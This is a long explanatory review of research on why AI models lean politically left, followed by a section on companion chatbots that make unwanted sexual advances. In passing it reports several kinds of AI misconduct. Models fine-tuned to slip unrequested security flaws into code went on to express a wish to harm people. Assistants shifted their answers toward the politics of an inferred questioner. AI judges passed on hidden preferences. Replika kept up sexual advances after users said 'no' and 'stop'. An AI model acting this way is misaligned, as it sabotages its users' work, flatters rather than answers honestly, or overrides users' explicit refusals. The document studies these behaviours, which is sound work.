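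Rozado writes that the lean might come from the base model's training text and emerge only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral. He also mentions that developers may have spread ChatGPT's lean by training other models on its answers, but he doubts that this could explain the lean in all 24 models.

He did show that post-training can set the direction of the lean. He fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 34,000 passages, either taken from left-leaning magazines and books or written by GPT-3.5 in a similar style, and its test results moved left. Fine-tuning another copy on about 32,000 right-leaning passages moved its results right. Each set contained roughly seven million tokens, or pieces of text, compared with the trillions used to train a base model. A developer can therefore override a model's existing lean with relatively little data. But this was deliberate political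 training, and ordinary post-training might have a much weaker effect or none.

### Following one model through RLHF

A better design is to save copies of the same model as training proceeds and test each one. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) did this at Anthropic in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They used models of seven sizes, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and tested copies after 0, 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 steps of RLHF.

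The researchers had a language model write up to 1,000 statements for each view they wanted to test, half that a person with that view would accept and half that the person would reject. They then asked each copy whether it would say each statement, and counted how often its answers matched those of a person with that view, such as a political liberal.

After full RLHF, the largest model's answers matched liberal views more than conservative ones. They strongly favoured immigration but also gun rights, an unusual combination for an American liberal. With more RLHF, a model's answers typically moved closer to those of the finished model. Larger models' answers were usually further from chance, as one would expect if small models were mostly guessing.

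RLHF made the model's answers match both liberal and conservative positions better, with a larger gain on the liberal side, according to Astral Codex Ten's *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?* A habit of saying yes can't explain this, because a model that agreed with every statement would match each side only half the time. Flaws in the test statements might explain it. Perez and colleagues mention that when they asked for statements the philosopher Derek Parfit would reject, the model often wrote ones that almost anyone would reject, such as support for slavery. If the political statements had the same flaw, a model could improve on both sides simply by becoming more coherent. The widening gap between the two sides is better evidence of a left shift, but if the base model already had a small gap, greater coherence could have widened it too.

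The developers had trained these models to be helpful but not to be harmless, so a model can move left during RLHF without any safety training. Perez and colleagues suspected an unintended influence from the people who supplied the preference data, and some reward models do lean left.

The same paper also reports that when a prompt began with a short biography of a liberal or conservative user, the largest base model adapted its political answers to that user about as much as the copies trained with RLHF did. The model could therefore tell the two sides apart and answer for either before any preference training. A model that can do this may not have a single political position for a questionnaire to measure.

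### Two studies of Llama 3.1 8B

Meta publishes the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and the assistant made from it, called Instruct. Two research groups compared this pair with different methods and reached rather different conclusions.

In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) gave both versions 12 scales from political science and psychology. The Instruct version scored more liberal by an average of 11% of each scale's range. The direct evidence for their conclusion that fine-tuning generally increases the liberal lean comes from this single pair of models.

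Nearly all of the 11% comes from two scales. The two versions differed by 95% of the range on a scale of sexism. On the right-wing authoritarianism scale, which measures support for strong leaders and traditional order and runs from 8 to 72, the score fell from 68 to 40. The other ten scales shifted by an average of about 1% in the conservative direction. The Instruct version moved a point away from the Democrats in party identification, and both versions took the liberal side on every item of Pew's ideology scale.

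The base version strongly agreed with every statement on the sexism scale and with a call for a "mighty leader" to destroy sinful new ways, yet it scored as liberal as possible on Pew's questions about government, poverty and immigration. Few people hold this combination of views. A model that tended to agree with any statement it saw would give the same answers on sexism without holding any particular view of women. Fine-tuning clearly taught the model to stop endorsing such statements, but the scales show little evidence that it also moved the model left on taxes or welfare.

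Neuman and colleagues also asked seven fully trained assistants to estimate how much of their lean came from fine-tuning, and the estimates averaged 11% too. This agreement is weak evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, the models have no record of how each stage of training changed them.

Tam gave the same two versions 84 sentence openings to continue. The base model took sides, but not always the same side. It continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". Given the name of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, it wrote in the foundation's voice. Given the name of the ACLU, a civil liberties group that conservatives often oppose, it wrote as "we". The Instruct version responded to all the political openings with descriptions or lists of arguments on both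 sides.

A base model may score near zero for political lean even if almost every sentence it writes is partisan, because each opening leads it to write as a different speaker and the speakers' leans average out.

Tam then looked inside the two versions. A model turns text into a list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. Tam had earlier given the Instruct version 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, recorded the 4,096 numbers at the eighteenth of its 32 layers, and trained a simple classifier to weight them so that their sum best separated Republican tweets from Democratic ones. These weights define a direction inside the model, and any new text can be scored by how far it lies along that direction, with positive scores on the Republican side.

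Post-training narrowed the spread of scores on the 84 openings. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.235, while the Instruct version's ranged from −0.01 to 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

Tam then broke the internal numbers down into "features", patterns that each respond to a recognisable kind of text. Tam identified five that responded to partisan content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy on abortion and guns. All five were occasionally active in the base model but stayed at zero on every opening in the Instruct version. Tam also artificially activated some of them while the models wrote. With the anti-Biden feature turned up, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct version still described them evenly.

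However, the partisan direction as a whole remained usable. In earlier work, Tam had steered the Instruct version along it and reversed the stance of the text it produced. On this account, post-training left the model's partisan knowledge in place but stopped ordinary prompts from bringing it out. Tam warns that a long conversation revealing the user's politics might bring it out again, but did not test this in the study.

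The measurements warrant caution. The classifier learned only from the Instruct version, so the base model's scores along that direction do not reliably indicate left or right, as Tam notes in a footnote. The scores also reflect style. The Instruct version averaged 0.169, on the Republican side, while writing neutral text. Most of that figure was a constant left over from the tweets, and the most influential feature responded to numbered points and formal citations, which Republicans in the sample used more often. If the Instruct version writes about everything in the same formal style, that alone would narrow the range of scores. Tam attributes the change to RLHF, but comparing a base model with an Instruct model measures the combined effect of all post-training.

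The two studies are compatible, given their different formats. Neuman and colleagues had the models pick from fixed answers, and the Instruct version rejected the sexist statements and was neutral about the "mighty leader". Tam let the same version write freely, and it gave both sides. Tam suggests that earlier research may have found a left lean only because it forced models to choose. That could be true of Llama 3.1 8B, but it isn't true of assistants in general. In the Washington Post's test, models that were free to include both sides gave one-sided, mostly left-wing answers.

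### Larger models and other languages

If incoherence hides a lean, larger models should appear to lean further because they answer more coherently. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in seven open assistants from the Llama, Qwen and Aya families. The study gave them the Political Compass test in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the surrounding prompt in each. The larger models in each family scored closer to the left-libertarian corner. Results for the 8-billion-parameter Aya model were scattered across the chart, while those for the 32-billion-parameter version clustered tightly on the libertarian left in nearly every language.

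Besides reducing noise, greater size might help a model learn more precisely how educated writers talk about politics, or absorb more from post-training. The study cannot separate these explanations because it included no base models. It does show that comparing a small base model with a large assistant mixes up the effects of size and post-training.

Political lean varied between languages by more than noise can explain. In the smaller Aya model, Turkish answers were firmly in the authoritarian-right quadrant, whereas random answers would have been near the centre. In the larger model, Turkish answers were closer to the centre but still outside the left-libertarian cluster. Slovenian, Polish and Persian answers also departed from the general trend in some models. English answers were among the furthest left.

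The model's Turkish training text may contain a different mix of politics from its English training text, which would suggest that the lean comes from that text. But developers also do much of their post-training in English, and its effects may carry over only partly to Turkish. Gurgurov and colleagues mention both the training text and the later tuning as possible reasons for the strong lean in English. Testing the base versions in both languages would help to decide between these explanations, if someone could get coherent answers from them.

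### The politics of the training text

Another approach is to examine the models' training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the data for three openly documented models, OLMo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B, which were trained on separate collections. Two language models together classified each English document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral category included all documents without political content.

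| Training text | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, base training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, last part of base training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, base training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, base training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
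| Preference data | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

These figures give some support to both hypotheses. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every collection, so a base model could learn a left lean from its pre-training data. But the imbalance is much greater in OLMo's post-training data, which is used last, to train the model to answer people. Political documents are rarer in that data, at under 3% of the total, and the imbalance could have arisen without anyone choosing documents for their politics.

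The ratios depend on the classifier's accuracy. In a hand-labelled sample of web documents, it identified 81% of the left-leaning texts and 89% of the right-leaning ones, so it may have undercounted left-leaning texts. It may instead have overcounted them, since Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning. Around 95% of the documents here are neutral, so even a low rate of such mistakes would add many to the left-leaning count.

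Ceron and colleagues next compared the text with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and the environment. For the text, they subtracted the number of documents opposing a policy from the number supporting it, and divided by the total of the two. For example, 300 documents in favour and 100 against would give 0.5. For the models, they used 239 statements from European voting guides and collected 2,160 answers per statement. Each statement came in several versions, including negated and reversed ones, so the answers of a model that agreed with everything would tend to cancel out.

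Policies with more support in the text also tended to get more support from the models, with a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Most of the base models already showed this pattern, and it persisted through OLMo's post-training.

This is the best evidence so far that base models have political tendencies, even though their answers are noisy. Random answers make every stance look weaker, but with enough repetition the stances can still be ranked by strength. Suppose the text supports three policies at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. An incoherent base model might score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 on them, and the finished assistant 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Both sets of scores correlate perfectly with the text's.

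The same example shows a limit of the method. The assistant's stances are six times as strong as the base model's, yet the correlation is 1 in both cases. Multiplying all the stances by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change a correlation. Post-training could therefore have strengthened the lean several times over without affecting the correlation.

A correlation also does not show that the text caused the answers. Support for protecting the environment is common among people who write on the web, among the raters who judge answers, and presumably among the staff of AI companies. Any of these groups could produce a match between an assistant and the text. Raters cannot explain a match in a base model they never influenced, so the base model results are more persuasive. Even for base models, though, collections of text differ in many ways besides how many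 documents support or oppose a policy, and the model also learns from the documents that the classifier labeled neutral.

The sample is also small. If the correlation was calculated from eight points, one for each issue, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.46 to 0.98. The political stances in the three base collections were very similar, so the study could not compare a model trained on left-leaning text with one trained on right-leaning text. Only OLMo came with its post-training data and intermediate versions, so the comparison between stages covers one family of models.

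### What each stage contributes

Neither hypothesis is right as it stands. The base models in these studies had already learned to write as people of many political views, from text in which the left was somewhat better represented, and the prompt largely determined which views they expressed. Post-training taught them to answer questions in a single voice, which makes a lean measurable. The developer's examples and raters can also change the lean at this stage.

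How much of the final lean comes from each stage is still unknown, because no before-and-after study has fully separated a change in political content from a gain in coherence. The collections of training text that Ceron and colleagues examined were politically very similar. If the large companies' unpublished training text is also similar from company to company, it can hardly explain why their results in the Post's test were so far apart. Most of that gap would have to come from post-training, while the lean inherited from the training text would help explain why nearly all the companies end up on the same side.

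An experiment could show more about when the lean appears than further correlations could. A developer would train two otherwise identical base models on text that differed only in its balance of left and right, give both the same post-training, and compare the assistants. The developer would then give copies of one base model different post-training. Rozado's fine-tuning was a small version of this second test. None of these studies attempted the first test, which is expensive because it requires training a base model at least twice.

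## Whether training for honesty and harmlessness favours liberal answers

Nearly all the large companies' assistants lean the same way, although the companies compete and choose their own examples and raters. Developers commonly say they want a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. If honest and harmless answers tend to be liberal, this shared aim would produce a lean without anyone intending it.

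Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that it has to follow. The argument runs in four steps:

1. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless.
2. These aims carry moral norms, such as avoiding harm, treating groups fairly and accepting the best available evidence.
3. The norms agree with left-leaning positions more than with right-leaning ones.
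4. A model that has learned the norms will therefore lean left.

Hagendorff concludes that researchers who call the lean a defect are working against alignment, the effort to make models behave well.

The aims of honesty and harmlessness clearly carry norms, since somebody has to decide what counts as harm. Hagendorff's argument depends mostly on the claim that these norms agree with the left. Hagendorff supports this claim with psychological research, in which liberals score higher on openness and reflective thinking, and with political research linking left-led governments to lower inequality, lower military spending and better public health. The psychological research is irrelevant, because the personality of the people who hold a view does not show whether a harmless chatbot would endorse it. The political research is more relevant, but the list of outcomes omits some that a conservative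 would put first, such as economic growth and crime.

### Whether avoiding harm favours one side

Both sides in the disputes over abortion, gun control and prison sentences claim to be preventing harm, so a model instructed to avoid harm would need further views to choose between them. How the instruction applies to abortion depends on whether a foetus is counted among those who can be harmed. It weighs heavily against abortion if the foetus is counted, and otherwise against making a woman continue a pregnancy she does not want. The dispute over gun control is partly about how many attacks guns make possible and how many they deter. A long prison sentence harms the prisoner and the prisoner's children, but it may prevent harm to future victims.

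Fairness also leaves political questions open, because it can mean that people in need receive more or that people keep what they earn. A wealth tax looks fair in the first sense and unfair in the second.

The argument works better for content that developers forbid, such as the hate speech, harassment and exclusionary material that Hagendorff mentions. A model trained hard never to demean a minority may apply some of that caution to debates on immigration or trans rights, where the conservative position often means restricting what members of a minority may do. But this would not explain a lean on economics, and GPT-5.5 supported higher taxes on the wealthy and single-payer health care in the Washington Post's test. The argument also does not easily account for the Anthropic models that Perez and colleagues tested, which seemed to move left without any harmlessness training.

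Hagendorff points out that denial of climate change and of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right, so an honest model will contradict the far right more often on those subjects. Other findings conflict with some views on the left, such as economists' broad agreement that strict rent control reduces the supply of rental housing. How often honesty favours each side depends on what people ask about.

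Whether honest and harmless answers count as liberal also depends on the place and time. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, scepticism about vaccines was not clearly associated with either American party. The lean that Gurgurov and colleagues measured also varied with the language of the question. What counts as harm does not change with the language, so a lean that came from harmlessness alone should have varied less. Safety training may carry over poorly from English into other languages, but in that case the lean depends on how the training was done as well as on its aims.

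### From "correlate" to "inevitable"

Hagendorff writes in the abstract that aligned models necessarily lean left, but in the body of the paper only that the norms used to align them "strongly correlate" with liberal principles. A correlation allows exceptions, such as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always gave both sides in the Post's test, and the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, which did the same in Tam's study. Nobody has shown that either model is less honest or more harmful than its left-leaning competitors.

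A model can be politically balanced without being indifferent to harm. It can refuse to help someone harass a neighbour and still set out both cases on a wealth tax. Hagendorff could reply that balance is itself a failure of alignment, since the paper holds that genuine neutrality "implies moral relativism or indifference to harm". But if balance alone makes a model misaligned, the claim that aligned models inevitably lean left becomes true by definition.

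Hagendorff also concedes a point that weakens the claim in the paper's title. Conservatives tend to give more moral weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity than liberals do, and Hagendorff writes that developers do not consider these values when they set the aims of alignment. Developers could add them, so the lean is a predictable result of the current aims. This claim is more modest than the title's and much better supported.

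Rozado moved a model to the right by deliberately fine-tuning it, and *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that a model tuned in this way also gave mostly right-leaning policy recommendations for the United States. Neither result shows that the model stayed honest and harmless, so they do little to settle whether training for those qualities inevitably produces a liberal lean.

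The lean also varies with who appears to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all of them leaned left when the prompt gave no hint of who was asking. When the questioner appeared to be a conservative Republican, the answers moved right, and these shifts were eight times as large as shifts to the left. The paper concludes that, without a hint, the models were accommodating a questioner they took to be liberal. The difference in size could also arise because models that already lean left have more room to move right. Under either explanation, a lean that came from a fixed commitment to avoiding harm should not weaken when the questioner appears to be a Republican.

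### Reward models that learned only true from false

Hagendorff's best experimental support comes from Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024). In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, they examined whether a reward model trained only to separate true statements from false ones would still favour one side's politics.

The political test used 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. Examples in MIT News' *Study* include a call for the law to require paid family leave and a statement that employers should decide. A reward model leans left on this test if it gives the left-leaning statements a higher average score.

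The researchers began with three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher, and the gap was wider in the larger models. Size may not explain the wider gap, because the models also differed in training data and methods.

They then trained their own reward models from Pythia base models of three sizes, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They used four collections of material:

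- TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw false answers from language models
- FEVER, claims about people, places and other things described on Wikipedia
- SciQ, science questions
- 4,000 simple truths and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini

A typical true statement is that the British Museum is in London, and a typical false one is that the Danube is the longest river in Africa. Yet the reward model scored left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection. Jad Kabbara, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the team was "quite surprised". The gap usually grew with model size, and the comparison between sizes is cleaner here because models of every size learned from the same material.

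The lean varied widely across topics. The table adds the study's regression estimates to give the gap on each topic. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Topic | Trained on ordinary preferences | Trained on true and false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
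| Animal rights | −1.36 | −0.01 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Hagendorff suggests that truthfulness training increases the leftward lean because a truthful model accepts the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate. The right-hand column does not fit this explanation well. The gap on climate change is small, and the largest gap in the left's favour is on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values. The same training also favoured conservative statements on the death penalty, a preference that facts about museums or rivers cannot justify.

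### Four readings of the result

The researchers used keywords to search the supposedly neutral material for political content. They found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other collections, including 35 items on climate change in SciQ. They removed what they found before the training described above, so any remaining political content is unlikely to explain much of the result.

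Style could also explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a reward model could score both lower for that reason. To check, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used only sequences of up to three words. On the truths and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini, it leaned in much the same way as the reward models, so style may explain that part of the result. On the other three collections, its lean was not clearly related to theirs. The classifier would miss subtler cues, such as a tone of calm explanation. A language model also wrote the political statements. When a small Gemma model classified them, it labelled the left-leaning statements liberal with more confidence than it labelled the right-leaning ones conservative, partly because some right-leaning statements expressed conservative ideas in the left's vocabulary.

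A third reading is that the base model had learned a real association between accuracy and party. If people who write accurately about science also tend to write favourably about unions, training a model to favour accurate statements could raise its scores for pro-union ones. Yoon Kim, an MIT computer scientist who did not work on the study, told MIT News that such models learn "entangled representations", meaning that they store different ideas in overlapping form, so training on one can shift another.

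The lean might also have been in Pythia from the start. A reward model starts as a copy of a language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that it keeps some of the original's values. The researchers examined ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model rated variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, rated variants of "Freedom" highest. The researchers traced the difference to the base models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. They measured broad values, not party politics. But Pythia's training text was the most left-leaning of the base collections that Ceron and colleagues examined,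 so Pythia could well have had a lean to pass on.

Training Pythia to score false statements above true ones would help to decide between the last two explanations. The resulting reward models should still favour the left if the lean was in Pythia from the start, but should favour the right if it came from an association between accuracy and the left.

### The assistant as a character

People's traits are correlated, and a model that learns from their writing learns the correlations too. An association between accuracy and party is one small example. The Anthropic researcher who traced the lean to educated writers was applying this idea to politics.

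Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pre-training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to the prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character in general.

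This explains why some models trained to put security flaws that no one asked for into code have gone on to express a wish to harm people. Someone who sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training is evidence of a malicious character. When the prompts explicitly request insecure code, the same answers are evidence only of obedience, and the broader malice does not appear.

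Training a model on apolitical answers could change its politics. Suppose that the training text has equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning writers, and that a gentle, carefully qualified style of answer is 2% more common among those on the left. One such answer raises the odds that its writer leans left from 1:1 to 1.02:1. If each answer were separate evidence, a hundred of them would raise the odds to 1.02¹⁰⁰, or about 7.2:1, a probability of 88%, even if they were all about plumbing. The true effect would be smaller, because the answers are not separate evidence and another gentle answer adds little after the first ten.

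Claude's stated tastes are an example of such a bundle. One essayist, who thinks of assistants as underspecified fictional characters, asked Claude about its preferences. It tended to name *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and *Invisible Cities* among its favourite books, San Francisco and Kyoto among its dream cities, and a Subaru Outback as its car. When it invented details about its life, it said it had been to college or done a postdoc. The essayist describes the character as an idealised liberal knowledge worker from Berkeley, and doubts that Anthropic set out to create one. A model trained to talk about "human flourishing" may also pick up other traits of the people who use that phrase.

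The essayist also found that a thin description produces a stereotype. A model given 300 words about a half-French character brought up wine and cheese in its first reply, but it played her convincingly when given the full text of the story she came from. On this view, a developer could avoid a liberal assistant by describing a different character in enough detail. A short instruction to be less liberal may instead produce a caricature of the right, which is one explanation for Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025.

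Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains. The theory is also flexible enough to fit many results after the fact, so researchers need to test it by predicting the direction of a change beforehand.

### Country music and sports teams

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on small sets of questions and answers, each about a single subject, then measured its views on unrelated subjects such as criminal justice and the environment. In the economics set, the answers were dry and defensible and never mentioned a party or politician. Another model scored the political lean of each response from 0 to 1.

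| Training material | Examples | Average shift (positive is left) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Business and finance advice, left-leaning | 62 | +0.131 |
| Business and finance advice, right-leaning | 62 | −0.135 |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | +0.152 |

Musical taste had a similar effect. A set of 100 answers favouring country music moved the models' political views to the right, and another set favouring pop, indie and hip-hop moved them to the left. Norms can't easily explain this, since liking country music is neither harmful nor unfair. One would expect this shift if the models inferred from the answers what kind of person would give them.

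The models trained on right-leaning economics also became more likely to choose right over left at a fork in the road, and clockwise over anticlockwise. No plausible character has that trait, so part of the effect may be a shallow association between words. The shifts were smaller in Google's Gemma 3. On an outside test built from opinion polls, GPT-4.1's partisan score moved only from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training.

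*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler mechanism for explicitly political material. In four models, the researchers found "general political neurons", which affect the model's stance on many topics at once. Suppressing these neurons during fine-tuning reduced how much a shift in stance on one topic spread to others. A model might therefore shift on many issues together without anything as complex as a character causing it.

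In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. Instead, both changed in much the same way, becoming more supportive of both gun rights and abortion. They also became less coherent. When asked to explain its answer on abortion, the coastal copy produced "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". About a hundred bare team names may reveal too little about a person to select a character, and the loss of coherence could have hidden a small effect. Still, the expected result would have been taken as support for the persona account, so this result should count against it.

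### Whether raters' traits pass through neutral judgements

Raters could be a more direct source of the lean. If most of them are liberal, their politics might influence the model even when they judge answers on non-political topics such as cooking. Researchers at Stanford tested a similar idea using raters' nationality instead of their politics. They took judgements of neutral conversations by raters in the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico, and trained a separate copy of a small Qwen model on about 600 pairs of answers from each country. They then compared each copy's answers to international survey questions with those of people in the four countries.

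The copies did not reliably take on the opinions of their raters' countries. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the American and British copies matched their own country better than the others by about 0.02, while the Chilean and Mexican copies matched theirs worse, and every margin of error included zero. The copies were also hard to tell apart by writing style, as a classifier distinguished American-trained from British-trained text 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model had only half a billion parameters and the training sets were small, so the study could have missed a weak effect. The result also covers only neutral conversations, whereas a rater who compares two answers about abortion can pass on a political view directly.

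AI judges may be different, because they may pass on preferences that are unrelated to the answers they grade. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, gave a judging model a liking for a particular animal and had it choose between meaningless lists of numbers written by another copy of the same model. Training on those choices tended to increase the second copy's liking for the animal. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar transfer through a judge's scores, but it was statistically significant in only 17 of 48 settings. The effects were small, and they detected none when the judge came from a different model family. A left-leaning AI judge could conceivably pass on its politics in the same way, though a liking for an animal is very different from a political outlook.

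On the persona account, a model could come to lean liberal even without liberal raters. A conservative rater who rewards polite, careful and well-qualified answers would push the model towards the kind of writer who produces them, and so perhaps towards that writer's politics. If so, hiring a politically balanced group of raters would do little to reduce the lean unless they also judged political answers.

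### What would separate the two accounts

If norms cause the lean, it should depend on what a model learns about harm, fairness and evidence, not on the voice in which it learns this. If a persona causes the lean, it should change with the voice and come with tastes that have no moral content, such as preferences for certain books and cars.

A developer could test this by training two assistants on the same facts, refusals and rules about harm. One would learn from answers written in the style of a Berkeley academic, and the other from answers in the style of, say, a courteous army doctor from rural Texas. Neither set of answers would mention politics. The norms account predicts that both assistants will have the same political lean, while the persona account predicts that the one trained on the doctor's answers will be further right. The developer would have to score the assistants' arguments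 separately from their tone, because a grader might mistake a Texan manner for a conservative opinion.

Graham and colleagues came closest to testing this when they rewrote their economics answers in a chatbot's usual friendly tone without changing the content, and the political shifts became smaller. Tone therefore matters, as the persona account predicts, perhaps because the chatbot tone evokes the familiar Assistant rather than a free-market economist. But the experiment varied the tone of answers that already had an economic slant, and it did not change the model's training on harm and honesty. It shows that tone can weaken a political shift, but not that the Assistant's own tone produced the original lean.

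## What sexual forwardness is and which models show it

The other half of the claim concerns sexual forwardness, which means introducing or escalating sexual content that the user has not asked for. Few researchers have measured how often models do this. It helps to separate four behaviours:

- **Compliance:** a user asks for an explicit scene, and the model writes it.
- **Introduction:** a user talks about a bad day at work, and the model replies with a sexual proposal.
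- **Escalation:** a user writes a first kiss, and the model turns it into an explicit scene.
- **Persistence:** a user tells the model to stop, and it carries on.

A model is sexually forward when it introduces sexual content, escalates it or persists with it. Complying with a request for such content is not forwardness, because a model that writes erotica for anyone who asks may never raise the subject itself. A chatbot can also flirt with users who showed no interest and still refuse a request for explicit content.

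A single neutral message can test for introduction, but testing for persistence takes at least two messages, because the user first has to decline something. Most safety tests send one message and grade one reply, so they cannot detect persistence.

On many platforms, someone other than the user writes the character that the model plays. If that person describes the character as flirtatious, the model is following instructions when it flirts, even though the user never asked for it. The product is then sexually forward, but its behaviour is weak evidence of the model's default behaviour.

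### A love story that turns explicit

Suppose a user asks a general assistant for a love story about two lighthouse keepers, and the model includes an explicit scene. The request allows for such a scene but doesn't call for one, since many published love stories have them and many don't. Wrongly including the scene is worse than wrongly leaving it out, because a user who wanted it can ask for it in the next message, while a user who didn't want it has already read it. The explicit version therefore counts as escalation. It would not if the user had asked for something steamy or had gone to a site for erotic fiction.

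Sexual forwardness is harder to judge in stories that a user and a model write together, because a partner who never moves the plot forward is dull. It helps to look at who takes each step. The model is escalating if its contributions keep getting more sexual while the user's stay at the level of a glance, but not if the user moves from a glance to a kiss and the model continues from there. Speed also matters. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that one user wanted a character to fall in love, but not right away, and complained that it proposed after a single compliment.

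Researchers can measure escalation by rating the user's message and the model's reply on the same scale. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) at Microsoft used four severity levels, from safe to high. In one of their examples, a user mentioned an interest in bondage and listed some equipment, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 replied with advice on using each item safely. The reply was rated higher than the message because it gave more detail, but few people would call safety advice a sexual advance. A higher rating is a good reason to read the reply, but it does not prove that the model was forward.

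### Companion chatbots

Replika is a companion chatbot from the company Luka, with more than ten million registered users as of October 2024. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) studied complaints that it made sexual advances. They began with 154,315 English-language Google Play Store reviews written between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped very short and fairly long reviews, then used software to keep only the negative ones, which left 35,105. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment. The researchers read these, rejected 240 as mistakes and sorted the other 800 by what the user described, into groups that could overlap.

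| What the user described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Advances that continued despite objections | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted photos, or requests for photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Advances used to sell a subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Settings or commands that failed to stop the behaviour | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances very early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| Uncomfortable roleplay | 23 | 2.9% |
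| Harassment, with too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

The percentages are shares of complaints about harassment, not of users. Drexel University's press release, *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, wrongly reports that "22% of users" experienced persistent disregard for their boundaries and 13% experienced unwanted photo exchanges. The 177 reviews are about 0.1% of all the reviews the researchers collected, and the full 800 are about 0.5%.

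Those smaller figures are not rates among users either. Most people who use an app never review it, and someone who receives an unwanted advance may write an angry review or just delete the app. The selection also lost some complaints, because a detailed account could exceed the limit of 68 tokens, and a user who otherwise liked the app could write a review that the software classed as positive. The researchers checked GPT-3.5 Turbo against human readers on a sample of 500 reviews, but in the full set they reread only the reviews it had flagged, so they would not have found the ones it missed.

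The reviews are better evidence of what the chatbot did than of how often it did it. They are especially informative about persistence, because many users described trying to make it stop by typing "no" and "stop", marking replies as bad, or changing the relationship setting. One user chose the "brother" setting to avoid advances and received them anyway. Some who had paid for the "romantic partner" setting also complained that the chatbot went further than they wanted. This is also escalation, because agreeing to a romance is not a request for everything that could follow.

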